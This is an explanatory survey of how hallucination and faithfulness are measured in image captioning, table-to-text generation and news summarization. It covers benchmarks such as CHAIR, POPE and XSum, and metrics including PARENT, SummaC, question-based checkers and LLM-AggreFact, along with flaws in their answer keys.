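Captions averaged about nine words in 2018 and now run to between 50 and 120, which leaves more room for a mistake. In 2018 the worst system named an absent object in 17.7% of its captions, and a higher rate now doesn't mean that captions have become less reliable. The per-object rates are closer, at 5.4% to 12.9% in 2018 and 6.5% to 9.7% for the five recent models. Longer captions also cover more of the real objects. When the limit for Qwen2.5-VL went from 64 to 128 tokens, the share of its captions with an absent object rose from 17.2% to 31.2%, but the share of real objects it mentioned also rose, from 42% to 57%. A model can therefore lower its CHAIR rate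 by describing less of the image, which is why *Attention-space Contrastive Guidance for Efficient Hallucination Mitigation in LVLMs* (2026) reports a measure of coverage next to it.

POPE has two problems of its own. The first is that its answer key contains errors. For *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) re-examined all 500 photographs. Of the questions whose official answer was "yes", 9.3% had the wrong answer and another 13.8% were ambiguous. For example, a scooter was labeled as a motorcycle, and parsley as broccoli. Fewer of the "no" answers were wrong (1.7%) or ambiguous (4.3%). Because most of the errors were false "yes" answers, the old key favored models that answer "yes" readily. With the corrected key, InternVL2.5-26B fell from first to tenth of 17 models, while the larger InternVL2.5-78B, which answers "yes" less readily, rose from twelfth to second.

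Some later work, including *Mask What Matters* (2026), uses the corrected key. The correction makes a large difference for a strong system such as the one in *SpecLook* (2026), which answers some questions after a single look at the image. Of those answers, 234 were marked wrong under POPE's original key, but 137 of them were right under the corrected key and 41 were answers to ambiguous questions, so most of the apparent hallucinations were errors in the test. Neuhaus and Hein also warn that the benchmark is close to saturated, since many models already get more than 90% of both kinds of question right.

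The second problem is how a program reads the model's answer. Jayakumar and Thilak (2026), in *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE*, examined a shortcut that compares the probabilities of the tokens "yes" and "no" instead of reading the model's reply. LLaVA-1.5 always replied with "Yes" or "No", capitalized and preceded by a space, which are different tokens, so the shortcut compared two replies that the model never gave. Correcting this raised LLaVA-1.5's adversarial F1 score from 76.1 to 82.2 without any change to the model. That 6.1-point gain was larger than the gap between the best and worst of the five open models they tested, which scored between 80.0 and 85.2 with a suitable method. It was also larger than the improvements reported in five of the six papers they surveyed, none of which states how it read the answers.

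This makes small gains on POPE hard to trust, and the evidence for remedies is mixed on CHAIR as well. Contrastive decoding, a popular approach, compares a model's predictions for the intact image and a degraded one, and favors words that depend on the intact image. *Contrast Where It Matters* found that its own version lowered CHAIR rates for all five recent models. But an older version raised LLaVA-1.5's rate on longer captions from 53.0% to 58.8%, and *BTS* (2026) found that none of the contrastive methods it tested reduced hallucination in captions.

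### Reports written from tables

Text is even easier to check against a table than against a photograph, because nobody has to annotate the table first. In *Challenges in Data-to-Document Generation*, Wiseman, Shieber and Rush (2017) collected about 4,900 professional reports on basketball games. They paired each report with a 628-entry table of the game's statistics and trained neural systems to write the report from the table.

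To check the results, the researchers built a second program that extracts facts from a report. It finds a name and a number in the same sentence, such as "Miami Heat" and "95", predicts what the number stands for, in this case points, and checks the result against the table. In the best neural system's reports, 71.8% of the extracted facts matched the table, compared with 99.3% for a simple template the researchers wrote with blanks for names and numbers. The neural system had the higher BLEU score, 14.5 to 6.8, because the template's wording was less like that of the human reports.

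The template's score is less impressive than it seems. The template ended every report with the same claim that one team would next play at home against the Dallas Mavericks and the other would travel to play the Bulls, which was invented for almost every game. The extraction program looked mainly for names paired with numbers, so this claim hardly affected the score.

The neural systems also invented details that did not involve numbers. One report on a game in Salt Lake City, the home of the Utah Jazz, said the visiting Houston Rockets won "in front of their home crowd". Wiseman and colleagues call this a hallucination, and note that the phrase probably had a high likelihood under the language model but had no support in the table.

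Human writers also add details that are not in the data, though theirs are usually true. A reporter who watched the game knows about the crowd, the injuries and the next opponent. The researchers also tried reports by fans, which often covered things missing from the statistics, and no system learned to write them well. *Revisiting Challenges in Data-to-Text Generation with Fact Grounding* (2020) removed statements from the professional reports if the tables did not support them. If those statements are left in, a system learns from examples that go beyond their source, and an evaluator who compares its output with those examples rewards it for doing the same.

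### Giving credit for what the table contains

In *Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation*, Dhingra, Faruqui and colleagues (2019) examined WikiBio, a collection that pairs the fact boxes of Wikipedia biographies with their opening sentences. They found that 62% of the sentences contained information that was not in the box, and described this as "hallucination in the reference text itself". Summarization researchers found the same problem in human-written summaries.

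One of their examples is Michael Dahlquist, whose box gives his dates, his birthplace (Seattle, Washington) and his occupation (drummer). The reference text calls him "a drummer in the Seattle band Silkworm", but the box does not mention the band. They compared three possible outputs, which all begin with his name and dates:

| Rest of the output, in short | BLEU | ROUGE | PARENT |
|---|---|---|---|
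| drummer with the Grateful Dead, a band from California | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| drummer, with no further detail | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| drummer from Seattle, Washington | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.84 |

BLEU ranks the first output highest even though it is false, and ROUGE ranks the third lowest even though it is the most informative. Dhingra and colleagues instead proposed PARENT (Precision And Recall of Entailed N-grams from the Table), which compares the output with both the reference text and the table, using runs of one to four words.

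The first part measures how much of the output is correct. A run of words gets full credit if it appears in the reference text. Otherwise, its credit is the share of its words that appear in the table. "Washington" is not in the reference text but is in the table, so it gets 1. "From Seattle" gets 0.5 because only one of its two words is in the table, and "Grateful Dead" gets 0.

The second part measures how much the output leaves out. It checks how much of the reference text the output covers, but gives little weight to words the table does not support, so a system is not penalized for omitting "Silkworm". It also checks how many of the table's entries the output mentions, which favors the third output over the second. PARENT then combines the two parts into one score.

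To test the measure, the researchers asked people to choose between pairs of texts and to count extra information against a text "even if it is true/valuable information", which is the older definition of hallucination applied strictly. Across two sets of systems, PARENT's average correlation with these judgments was 0.84, compared with 0.48 for BLEU and about zero for ROUGE. On another collection, where people had written the reference texts to fit the data, the correlations were much closer, at 0.85 for the better version of PARENT and 0.82 for BLEU. PARENT is less useful for single sentences, where it agreed with people about which of two texts was better only 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

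PARENT makes some of these errors because it simply matches words. Dahlquist died in Skokie, Illinois, so "born in Skokie" would get credit for "born" and "Skokie", which are both in the table. The bridge example shows another gap. If the source were a table with the entries "approved", "Tuesday" and "May", PARENT would give no credit for the "4" in (c), "The approved bridge costs 4 million", unless the reference text happened to include the cost.

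Dhingra and colleagues accepted this exception because a system was very unlikely to produce the same extra detail as the human writer. That was reasonable for systems trained only on pairs of tables and sentences. A current language model may well have been trained on Dahlquist's Wikipedia page, so it could add "Silkworm" from its training data and get full credit.

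## What are intrinsic and extrinsic errors in a summary?

A program can count errors by checking text against a table or a set of outlined objects. A news article has no comparable list of items to check, and summarizers have to reword it, so early researchers relied on people to judge whether the article supported a summary. Some summarization systems avoid most of the risk of false content by copying whole sentences. *Abstractive* systems write their own sentences, and the first counts of false content came from neural systems of this kind.

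### The first counts

Cao, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Faithful to the Original*, believed they were the first to study the problem. They examined a system that shortened a single news sentence into a headline. Of 100 headlines, they judged 68 faithful and 27 "fake", and the other 5 were too incomplete to judge. One source sentence reported that the repatriation of Bosnian Muslims had been delayed because the UN refugee agency had pulled out of a scheme for returning refugees. In the system's headline, the Muslims were "postponed" and the agency had pulled out of Bosnia. Almost all the words came from the source, but the system had connected them wrongly. It tended to treat words near a verb as the verb's subject or object. When the researchers also gave a system short statements of who did what, extracted from the source sentence, the number of fake headlines fell to 6.

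In *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness*, Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019) studied summaries of whole articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. The summaries averaged between 54 and 72 words. Nine paid online workers judged whether each sentence was "correct given the information in the article". Across 100 articles, the three systems made at least one error in 8%, 25% and 26% of their summaries. The system with the 8% rate reworded the articles least and had the lowest ROUGE scores. One of its summaries said that Prince George "is due to give birth to her second child", which merged a clause about the prince with one about his mother.

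Researchers had no common name for the fault. Ji and colleagues note that papers on summarization variously discussed faithfulness, factual errors and factual consistency.

### Where the unsupported content comes from

Maynez and colleagues divided hallucinations into two kinds, intrinsic and extrinsic. By their definition, a summary is hallucinated if it contains any span of words that the article does not support. Paraphrases and anything a reader can infer from the article do not count.

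- *Intrinsic hallucinations* result from "synthesizing content using the information present in the input document". The system takes terms or ideas from the article but misrepresents them. One summary called Sadiq Khan a "former London mayor". The article mentions both Khan and the office of mayor, but does not say that he had held it.
- *Extrinsic hallucinations* are "model generations that ignore the source material altogether". The word "altogether" is too strong for their own examples, which include a single year in a summary that otherwise keeps to the topic. Elsewhere they describe this kind more usefully, as adding information that a reader cannot directly infer from the article.

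In the bridge example, the two outputs about the cost, (c) and (d), are extrinsic errors. Outputs (b) and (f) are intrinsic errors because they misrepresent the council's decision and the starting month given in the source.

The last two are not clear-cut. Maynez and colleagues count "Nigel", the wrong first name for Zac Goldsmith, as extrinsic because it does not occur in the article, even though it conflicts with the name given there. By the same reasoning, an annotator could call (f) extrinsic, since "June" is not in the source. "The council approved the bridge in May" would be a clearer intrinsic error, because it attaches a date from the source to the wrong event. An intrinsic error also need not contradict the source; the election article, for example, does not show whether Khan had been mayor. Intrinsic and extrinsic errors therefore only roughly correspond to contradicted and merely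 unsupported statements.

### Five hundred BBC articles

To count both kinds, Maynez and colleagues drew 500 random articles from the test portion of XSum, a collection of 226,711 BBC articles with one-sentence summaries. For each article, they took a summary from each of four systems plus the journalist's own, for 2,500 summaries in all. Three annotators read each summary alongside its article, marked every unsupported span and labeled it intrinsic or extrinsic. The annotators had practiced in two pilot studies and were told to ignore the quality of the summary.

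| Share of 500 summaries | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Either kind | Faithful, or unfaithful but factual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PTGEN, which can copy words from the article | 19.9% | 63.3% | 75.3% | 27.3% |
| TConvS2S, which also uses the article's topics | 17.7% | 71.5% | 78.5% | 26.9% |
| TranS2S, trained only on XSum | 19.1% | 68.1% | 79.3% | 25.3% |
| BertS2S, trained first on a large body of other text | 16.9% | 64.1% | 73.1% | 34.7% |
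| The journalists | 7.4% | 73.1% | 76.9% | not tested |

Some summaries contained both kinds, so the first two columns add up to more than the third.

A summary counted as hallucinated only if all three annotators had marked the same word. By that rule, about 77% of the 2,000 system summaries were hallucinated. But the next stage of the study treated 1,869 of the 2,000, or 93%, as containing some hallucination, apparently because one annotator's mark was enough there. The annotators' agreement about individual words ranged from 0.67 to 0.73, where 1 is perfect, depending on who or what had written the summaries.

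Counting the summaries that contain errors also doesn't measure how much of each summary is unsupported. PTGEN had the lowest share of summaries with an extrinsic hallucination, slightly below BertS2S, but its hallucinated spans were longer. The annotators marked 12,075 of PTGEN's words as extrinsic, compared with 9,302 for BertS2S.

In the next stage, three annotators judged whether each hallucinated summary was nevertheless true. A summary counted as factual only if all three found support for everything in it. Among summaries with an extrinsic hallucination, the share that were factual ranged from 3.5% for PTGEN to 10% for BertS2S. Across the four systems, about 94% of these summaries were erroneous. BertS2S probably did best because its earlier training had exposed it to more facts about the world.

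This does not mean that 94% of the added details were false. The annotators judged whole sentences, so a summary that got the candidate's name wrong counted as erroneous even if its "2016" was correct. Summaries on which the annotators disagreed also counted as erroneous.

### Why the journalists "hallucinated" too

The journalists' sentences contained unsupported material about as often as the systems' did because of how XSum was built. Its compilers removed each article's introductory sentence and used it as the "summary" of the rest. A journalist uses that sentence to give full names, places and dates, and doesn't have to repeat them further down, so the remaining text may not support them.

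Other researchers have looked at what the opening sentences added. *Improving Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization with Contrast Candidate Generation and Selection* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) found unsupported names in 35.9% of the same 500 sentences and unsupported numbers in 18.2%. *Faithful to the Document or to the World?* (Dong, Wieting and Verga, 2022) found that 59.9% of the places named in the opening sentences across XSum did not appear in the article. Journalists occasionally produced intrinsic hallucinations as well. Maynez and colleagues give the example of writing "President Obama" when the article discusses Obama and the presidency without saying that he holds the office.

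Developers train summarization systems on the same kind of pairs. If the 204,045 training pairs resemble the sample, roughly 157,000 of them train a system to write something its source does not support. Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, found signs that systems learn specific facts this way. They compared two models that fill in a missing name in a summary, one trained on XSum and the other on CNN and Daily Mail articles. The XSum model assigned a high probability to many true but unsupported names, while the other model assigned them a very low one, which suggests that the knowledge came from the XSum training pairs.

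A more faithful summary can score lower on ROUGE because the journalists' sentences are also the reference texts. Chen and colleagues built a program that replaces unsupported names and numbers in a summary with ones from the article. In a sample of 95 summaries it changed, the share that experts judged faithful rose from 24% to 60%, but the ROUGE score of the changed summaries fell from 38.6 to 36.6.

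The rate of extrinsic hallucination on XSum is therefore a poor measure of a writer's reliability, since the journalists had a higher rate than any of the systems. The intrinsic rate is more informative, because the systems' rates were more than twice the journalists' rate. Maynez and colleagues presumed the journalists' sentences to be factual and didn't check whether their additions were true, but it is hard to believe that 94% of those additions were wrong.

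### Should a true addition count as an error?

Researchers have disagreed about outputs like (c), the correct but unsupported cost of the bridge. Maynez and colleagues accept such additions if they improve the summary. They argue that people naturally draw on what they know when they summarize, and that a good sports report reflects an understanding of the game. They also acknowledge that the field had not reached a consensus.

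Others take the stricter view. Falke and colleagues write that information absent from the article is undesirable in a summary even if the article does not contradict it. In *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021) treat the article as the "world" for judging factuality, so a summary should contain only what a reader can deduce from the article. By this standard, (c) is a factual error even though it is true.

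Cao, Dong and Cheung make the case for tolerance with a summary of a speech on the migrant crisis. The article refers only to "Mr Juncker", while the summary calls him European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker. Both additions are correct, and they help a reader who doesn't know who he is. To see how common this was, the researchers checked 2,838 names, dates, numbers and similar items in 800 summaries that BART, a newer system, had written for XSum articles:

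- The article supported 67.7% of them.
- 15.5% were unsupported but true, which the researchers call *factual hallucinations*.
- 14.8% were unsupported and either false or impossible to confirm online.
- 1.9% were intrinsic hallucinations, such as a place from the article attached to the wrong thing.

Slightly more than half of the extrinsic additions were therefore true, whereas the earlier study found a 94% error rate. The results differ partly because BART was a stronger system and partly because the studies counted errors differently. Cao, Dong and Cheung judged each item separately, so a correct first name counted as correct even if the rest of the sentence was wrong. Their figure is a better guide to whether an added name is true, while the earlier one is a better guide to whether a reader can trust the whole sentence.

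Tolerating (c) is only practical if something can tell it apart from (d), the false cost. Cao, Dong and Cheung tried to do this by computing two probabilities for each name:

*prior = probability of the name, given the rest of the summary*

*posterior = probability of the name, given the rest of the summary and the article*

False additions tended to have low values for both. A classifier that used these values and checked whether the name appeared in the article was 91% accurate at deciding whether an item was factual, compared with 81% for checking the name alone. But when the classifier had to sort items into supported, true but unsupported, and false, only 61% of those it labeled true but unsupported really were, which is too unreliable for a reader who wants to accept only true additions.

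Dong and colleagues looked for evidence outside the article instead. In one example, an article describes a fire at the company Plasgran in Wimblington, and a system placed the fire in Oxfordshire. Wikidata, a public database of facts, links Wimblington to Cambridgeshire, the county the journalist named. About a third of the places missing from XSum articles were one link away from something the article mentioned. The researchers built a program that removes the names from a finished summary and uses such links to help fill the gaps.

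For places not mentioned in the article, the program raised the share of names matching the journalist's choice from 68.7% to 73.4%. People who compared the old and new names preferred the new one in 26.7% of cases and the old one in 22.3%, and rated the rest equally good or equally bad. Two automatic measures of faithfulness fell slightly, as expected when a system adds more facts from outside the article. The program did worse with the names of people and organizations. For organizations not mentioned in the article, the share of matches fell from 66.8% to 50.1%.

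The stricter rule also has a drawback, which can be seen in the program by Chen and colleagues. One summary said that Helmut Kohl had died at 87. The program found no support for the age in the article and replaced it with 39, a number that did appear there. Kohl did die at 87, so the program had turned a true extrinsic hallucination into a false intrinsic one. In their sample of corrected summaries, the share with extrinsic hallucinations fell from 72% to 9%, but the share with intrinsic ones rose from 2% to 29%. Deleting unsupported details would have been safer than replacing them.

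Much of the disagreement arises because summaries serve different purposes. A reader who wants to know what a document says needs the strict rule, while someone reading the news will find "Cambridgeshire" more useful than an unexplained village name. Dong and colleagues offer a partial solution, because readers can at least check an addition taken from Wikidata, which in effect becomes a second source for the summary.

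### Finer types of error

"Intrinsic" covers mistakes as different as a wrong date and a false claim about what caused what. Pagnoni and colleagues therefore classified errors by the part of the statement that was wrong. Their seven types can be applied to the announcement about the bridge, with new outputs where the original six have no example:

| Type | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Relation | What happened | (b) The council rejected the bridge. |
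| Entity | Who or what was involved | The mayor approved the bridge. |
| Circumstance | The time, place or manner | (f) Work begins in June. |
| Coreference | A pronoun refers to the wrong thing or to nothing clear | The council approved the bridge. She begins in May. |
| Discourse link | The order or causal connection of events | The council approved the bridge after work began. |
| Out of article | The article does not contain the information | (c) and (d), on the cost |
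| Grammar | The sentence is too garbled to mean anything | The bridge approved have begins. |

This makes (f) easier to classify, because it is a circumstance error whether or not "June" appears in the source. The scheme does not distinguish (c) from (d), which is consistent with the strict view.

Three annotators applied these types to 2,250 summaries of articles from XSum and from CNN and the Daily Mail. On XSum, 92% of the summaries contained an error, most often information from outside the article or a wrong entity. On CNN and the Daily Mail, 43% contained an error, most often a wrong entity or an unclear or wrong reference. Maynez and colleagues had argued that a problem in one-sentence summaries must also be a problem in longer ones. The longer summaries did contain errors, but the rate was lower and the mix was different, so the XSum figures should not be applied to summarization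 in general.

On CNN and Daily Mail articles, systems pretrained on large amounts of other text made fewer errors about who did what and when than less advanced systems did. A larger share of their remaining errors involved pronouns and the links between sentences.

The error rates depend heavily on how researchers ask the question. Falke and colleagues also tested two of the systems and found errors in 8% and 25% of their summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, while Pagnoni and colleagues found errors in 26% and 62%. The two studies used different samples, but annotators given a list of possible faults, including bad grammar and unclear pronouns, will probably also notice more of them. Labels for the type of error are less reliable than judgments of whether a sentence contains one. Agreement on whether a sentence contained an error was 0.58, while agreement on the type was only 0.39 for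 sentences that all three annotators considered wrong.

### When the article is wrong

All of these studies used news articles, which researchers could assume were accurate. Maynez and colleagues relied on this assumption when they told annotators that a summary contradicting the article was not factual. Under this rule, (f) would have been marked as not factual, even though it correctly gives June as the start of the work. They also counted every faithful summary as factual without checking it, so (e), "Work begins in May", would have been counted as factual even though it is false. Assuming the articles were accurate probably made little difference for BBC news, but "factual" in their results therefore means true according to the article and compatible background knowledge.

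Chat models know enough to notice some mistakes in the documents they summarize. In *Harmful Factuality*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced names and similar details in 1,000 Wikipedia texts with wrong ones and asked models to summarize the texts. A text might call Confucius a US philosopher of the Civil War period, for example. They counted a summary as a harmful correction if it restored the original detail and left out the planted one, as (f) does with the month. They consider this harmful because someone who summarizes a student's essay or a legal document needs to know what it says, including its errors.

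GPT-4.1 made such corrections for about 6% of the altered details and GPT-4o for just over 5%. These rates are calculated over all altered details, including those the summary did not mention, so the rates among mentioned details are higher. Smaller models made fewer corrections. GPT-4o-mini's rate was about half that of GPT-4o, and the smallest Llama model's was about half that of the largest one tested. Models with more knowledge are apparently more likely to contradict the source.

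The position of the error mattered even more. GPT-4o corrected 11.8% of the altered details in the first quarter of a text but only 1% of those in the last quarter. This could be because models attend more to the beginning, or because Wikipedia articles begin with their most important facts.

Telling the models to use only the given text and not their own knowledge roughly halved the rate for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and the exact rates may not hold for newer ones. The original request was only to summarize the text, which leaves open whether a model should repeat a mistake, correct it or point it out.

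## How does an entailment metric judge faithfulness?

Maynez and colleagues had annotators read every summary alongside its article, which is too slow for developers who want to check every new version of a system. The PASCAL competitions had already tested programs on a similar judgment, so researchers tried to automate the annotators' work with classifiers trained for textual entailment, also called natural language inference. According to *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (2026), Falke and colleagues were the first to use such classifiers to check summaries, in 2019.

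### From three verdicts to one score

The basic method has four steps:

1. Train a classifier on a large collection of sentence pairs that people have labeled as entailment, contradiction or neither.
2. Give it the source as the first text (the *premise*) and the system's output as the second (the *hypothesis*).
3. The classifier returns three probabilities, one for each verdict, which add up to 1.
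4. Use the probability of entailment as the faithfulness score. For a yes-or-no answer, choose a threshold and accept any output that scores above it.

The method needs neither a reference text nor any facts about the world. For the announcement about the bridge, a good classifier might return these probabilities, which are invented for illustration:

| Output | Supported | Neither | Contradicted |
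|---|---|---|---|
| (a) The council approved the bridge. | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| (b) The council rejected the bridge. | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.97 |
| (c) The approved bridge costs 4 million. | 0.03 | 0.95 | 0.02 |
| (d) The approved bridge costs 9 million. | 0.03 | 0.95 | 0.02 |
| (e) Work begins in May. | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| (f) Work begins in June. | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.93 |

The entailment scores clearly separate (a) from (b), which word overlap does not. The two costs, (c) and (d), get the same score. Although (e) is false, it gets the highest score, as it should in a measure of faithfulness.

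Real entailment classifiers only partly match human judgments of faithfulness. Maynez and colleagues trained one on MultiNLI, a standard collection of sentence pairs, and compared its scores with their annotators' judgments. The correlation was 0.431, compared with 0.197 for ROUGE-1, which counts shared single words, and 0.044 for a method based on question answering. The entailment score correlated less strongly with whether a summary was factual (0.264), as expected, because the classifier checks the summary only against the article.

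A correlation of 0.431 is moderate, and the classifier also overestimated faithfulness. It classified 41.8% of the summaries by BertS2S, the best system in the study, as entailed by their articles, while the annotators found only 26.9% faithful.

The scores were still useful for choosing between summaries. For each article, the researchers chose the one with the highest entailment score from the four systems' summaries. This raised the share of faithful summaries from BertS2S's 26.9% to 31.5%, but the ROUGE-1 score fell from 38.4 to 35.9. Some loss was likely, because the other three systems had much lower ROUGE scores. When the researchers trained the classifier further on their annotators' judgments, ROUGE-1 rose to 37.3 and the faithful share was about the same (31.7%), so more than two thirds of the chosen summaries still contained something unsupported.

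### Splitting the article into sentences

Other early attempts did worse. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) reports that choosing summaries by entailment could increase the number of errors, and that in another test, off-the-shelf classifiers were right only 52% of the time. Laban and colleagues attributed this to a mismatch in length, because the classifiers had learned from pairs of single sentences but researchers were giving them whole articles. In one example, a classifier gave entailment a probability of 0.91 for a four-sentence document and a three-sentence summary, even though nothing in the document supported the summary's last sentence.

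The SummaC method compares every sentence of the source with every sentence of the summary. For each summary sentence, it keeps only the score from the source sentence that supports it most strongly, then averages these best scores. In the same example, the best scores were 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, so the summary scored 0.67, and the 0.04 identified the unsupported sentence.

Suppose a system summarizes the council's announcement by writing (a) and then (f): "The council approved the bridge. Work begins in June." With invented scores again, the comparison could look like this:

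| Source sentence | (a) The council approved the bridge. | (f) Work begins in June. |
|---|---|---|
| The council approved the bridge on Tuesday. | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| Work begins in May. | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| **Best score** | **0.98** | **0.03** |

*summary score = (0.98 + 0.03) ÷ 2 = 0.505*

If the system had copied "Work begins in May" instead, the second column's best score would be about 1.00 and the summary would score 0.99.

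Averaging sentence scores works less well for long outputs. If nine sentences score 0.98 and one false sentence scores 0.03, the average is still about 0.89. *TRUE* (2022), a comparison of faithfulness metrics, found that such metrics can miss a small error in an otherwise accurate text. It suggests using the lowest score instead of the average, which would catch more errors but also reject more good texts.

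Laban and colleagues also built a version that doesn't depend on a single best score. It sorts all the scores for a summary sentence into 50 bins and uses a small trained component to turn the resulting distribution into one number. They tested both versions on six collections of human judgments, including those by Maynez and colleagues, and measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of supported texts a method accepts and the share of unsupported texts it rejects. Guessing gets 50%. The simple version reached 72.1% and the trained one 74.4%, compared with 69.4% for the best earlier method.

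Splitting the text helped some classifiers much more than others. With a classifier trained only on MultiNLI, it raised the simple version's balanced accuracy from 56.4% to 70.3%. But a classifier also trained on VitaminC, a dataset based on Wikipedia revisions, reached 72.1% whether or not the text was split. Many VitaminC examples pair a statement with two versions of a Wikipedia sentence, one that supports it and one that refutes it, which may have taught the classifier to notice small differences. Better training data can therefore partly solve the problem of long sources. Even so, *TRUE* found that the three best metrics it tested, including SummaC, became less accurate when the source was longer than about 200 words.

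### Corrupted sentences and generated questions

FactCC also uses a classifier but trains it on different data, made by altering sentences from news articles by rule. Some changes preserved the meaning, such as paraphrasing, and others reversed or distorted it, such as adding a negation. This produced a million labeled examples without human annotation.

Goyal and Durrett (2021), in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, found that simple errors generated by rule did not resemble the ones that summarization systems make on XSum. FactCC's results fit this finding. When Laban and colleagues tested it, its balanced accuracy was 75.9% on its developers' own collection of summaries but only 57.6% on the XSum summaries that Maynez and colleagues had annotated.

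Another family of metrics, which includes *FEQA* (2020) and QAGS, the method of Wang, Cho and Lewis, uses questions. One program picks phrases from the output and writes a question that each phrase answers. For (f), the question would be "When does work begin?", and the output's answer is "June". A second program answers the same question from the source and finds "May". If the source has no answer, as with a question about the bridge's cost, the program should report that. The metric compares the two answers to each question, which makes it easy to see which detail is wrong, and then averages the results over all the questions.

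The questions can be misleading, however. For (b), the program might generate the question "Who rejected the bridge?" An inaccurate answering program would find "the council" in the source, and because the answers matched, the error would go unnoticed. Maynez and colleagues found real cases, including a summary that claimed a coal mine had collapsed "as a result of the loss of a coal mine". The generated question was what type of mine had collapsed, and the summary and the article both gave the answer "coal". The researchers suggest that such errors, along with question generators that had never been trained on machine-written summaries, explain the correlation of only 0.044.

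Later versions did much better. Q², for example, was designed for dialogue and uses an entailment classifier to compare the two answers, so they don't have to match word for word. Question-based methods are also slow. On the same hardware, QuestEval, which is question-based, checked 23 documents a minute, while SummaC checked about 430.

### General checkers and language models as judges

Researchers then began to train checkers on many tasks at once. AlignScore was trained on 4.7 million examples, which *CHI* (2026) describes as coming from 15 entailment datasets. *MiniCheck* (2024) used far fewer examples but made them harder. It had GPT-3.5 break a claim into separate facts and GPT-4 write two sentences for each fact, so that a reader would need both to conclude that the fact was true. GPT-4 then wrote a document containing all of these sentences, and versions that each left one out. The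 original document supports the claim, and a version with a missing sentence usually doesn't, although the wording is nearly the same. A checker trained on about 14,000 synthetic examples and 21,000 from an existing entailment collection beat AlignScore.

The simplest approach, which needs no special training, is to give a general language model the document and the claim and ask whether the document supports the claim. In *MiniCheck*'s tests, GPT-4 did slightly better this way than the paper's own checker, with a balanced accuracy of 75.3% against 74.7%, but checking 13,000 claims cost $107 with GPT-4 and 24 cents with the paper's checker. The same research group's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* warns that checking an answer with GPT-4 can easily cost ten times as much as producing it.

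Language models are now also tested on how well they judge faithfulness. *Thomson* (2026) tests a new model on benchmarks that include summaries annotated by Falke and colleagues and by Maynez and colleagues. The model must answer yes or no to whether the article supports each summary.

### How the metrics compare

Three benchmarks cover most of these methods. Each column below uses different texts, and the middle one also uses a different measure, so scores are comparable only within a column.

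| Method | SummaC's six collections (2021) | TRUE (2022) | LLM-AggreFact (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FactCC | 62.8 | 66.7 | |
| FEQA | 58.7 | | |
| QuestEval | 69.4 | 71.4 | |
| Q² | | 80.7 | |
| QAFactEval, also based on questions | | | 66.5 |
| SummaC, simple version | 72.1 | 81.4 | 67.9 |
| SummaC, trained version | 74.4 | | 62.1 |
| Large entailment classifier, text not split | | 81.5 | |
| AlignScore | | | 70.4 |
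| MiniCheck, best version | | | 74.7 |
| GPT-4 as a judge | | | 75.3 |

*TRUE* covers summaries, dialogue, paraphrases and claims about Wikipedia. It reports the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a supported text gets a higher score than an unsupported one. AUC is multiplied by 100 here, so chance is 50. The advantage over word overlap was clearest for sentence pairs with nearly the same words in a different order. In one pair, the first sentence has Tommy Lee producing some tracks on which Michael Beinhorn played drums, and the second swaps the two names. Counting shared words scored 51 on these pairs, while the large entailment classifier scored 86 and Q² scored 90.

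Entailment and question answering also made different mistakes. Averaging the scores of the three best methods raised the overall result from 81.5 to 86.0.

AUC doesn't require a threshold, but a developer who wants to filter out bad summaries has to choose one. *Schroedinger's Threshold* (2024), which tests metrics on the same collections, argues that a good AUC doesn't necessarily predict accuracy. In *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization*, Tang, Goyal and colleagues (2022) found that the best threshold for every metric they examined was higher for articles from CNN and the Daily Mail than for XSum, so a threshold suited to one will often be wrong for the other.

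The AggreFact benchmark combines nine collections of human judgments and groups the summaries by the age of the system that wrote them. The main finding was that the metrics had become good at detecting errors that newer systems no longer made. On CNN and Daily Mail articles, QAFactEval had a balanced accuracy of 80.3% for systems from around 2017 and 2018, but only 61.6% for newer ones such as BART. The simple version of SummaC fell from 76.3% to 63.3%. Most of the annotated summaries came from the older systems, which made obvious mistakes such as repeating themselves, so an overall average hid the decline. The decline did not appear on XSum.

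ChatGPT's accuracy on the newer CNN and Daily Mail summaries depended on the prompt. It was 66.2% when the researchers asked for a direct verdict and 49.7%, no better than guessing, when they asked it to reason step by step first. They tested an early version, and language models have since become much better at judging faithfulness.

Tests have continued to go out of date as systems write longer and more complex texts. *DeepFact* (2026) tested checkers on claims from AI-written research reports. Its own checker was 83.4% accurate, 24.9 percentage points above the best traditional fact-checker.

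### The standings in November 2026

LLM-AggreFact has grown to eleven collections with 29,320 claims, most of them written by language models. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports that the best published average on the LLM-AggreFact leaderboard was about 79.5% on 15 November 2026, achieved by nimble-v4-max, a model that answers a question with probabilities instead of text. The paper's own system, which combines the verdicts of three models from different companies, scored 79.51%. On about 3,000 of the claims, one of the three, a general-purpose frontier model, scored 79.6% alone and the full system scored 80.0%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

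The top score has therefore risen by only about four points since GPT-4's result in 2024, although language models have improved greatly in other ways. Errors in the answer key partly explain the small gain. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) re-examined 1,749 examples from 14 benchmarks, including the eleven in LLM-AggreFact, and found that 6.7% had the wrong label and another 9.1% were ambiguous. One ambiguous case depended on knowing that "United" and the "Red Devils" are both names for Manchester United. Correcting the labels and removing the ambiguous cases raised the score of the best model in the paper's ranking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 76.0 to 86.0 and moved MiniCheck from second place to fifth of nine. The paper rechecked only examples where at least one of four language models disagreed with the official label, so the corrections probably favor language models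 to some degree.

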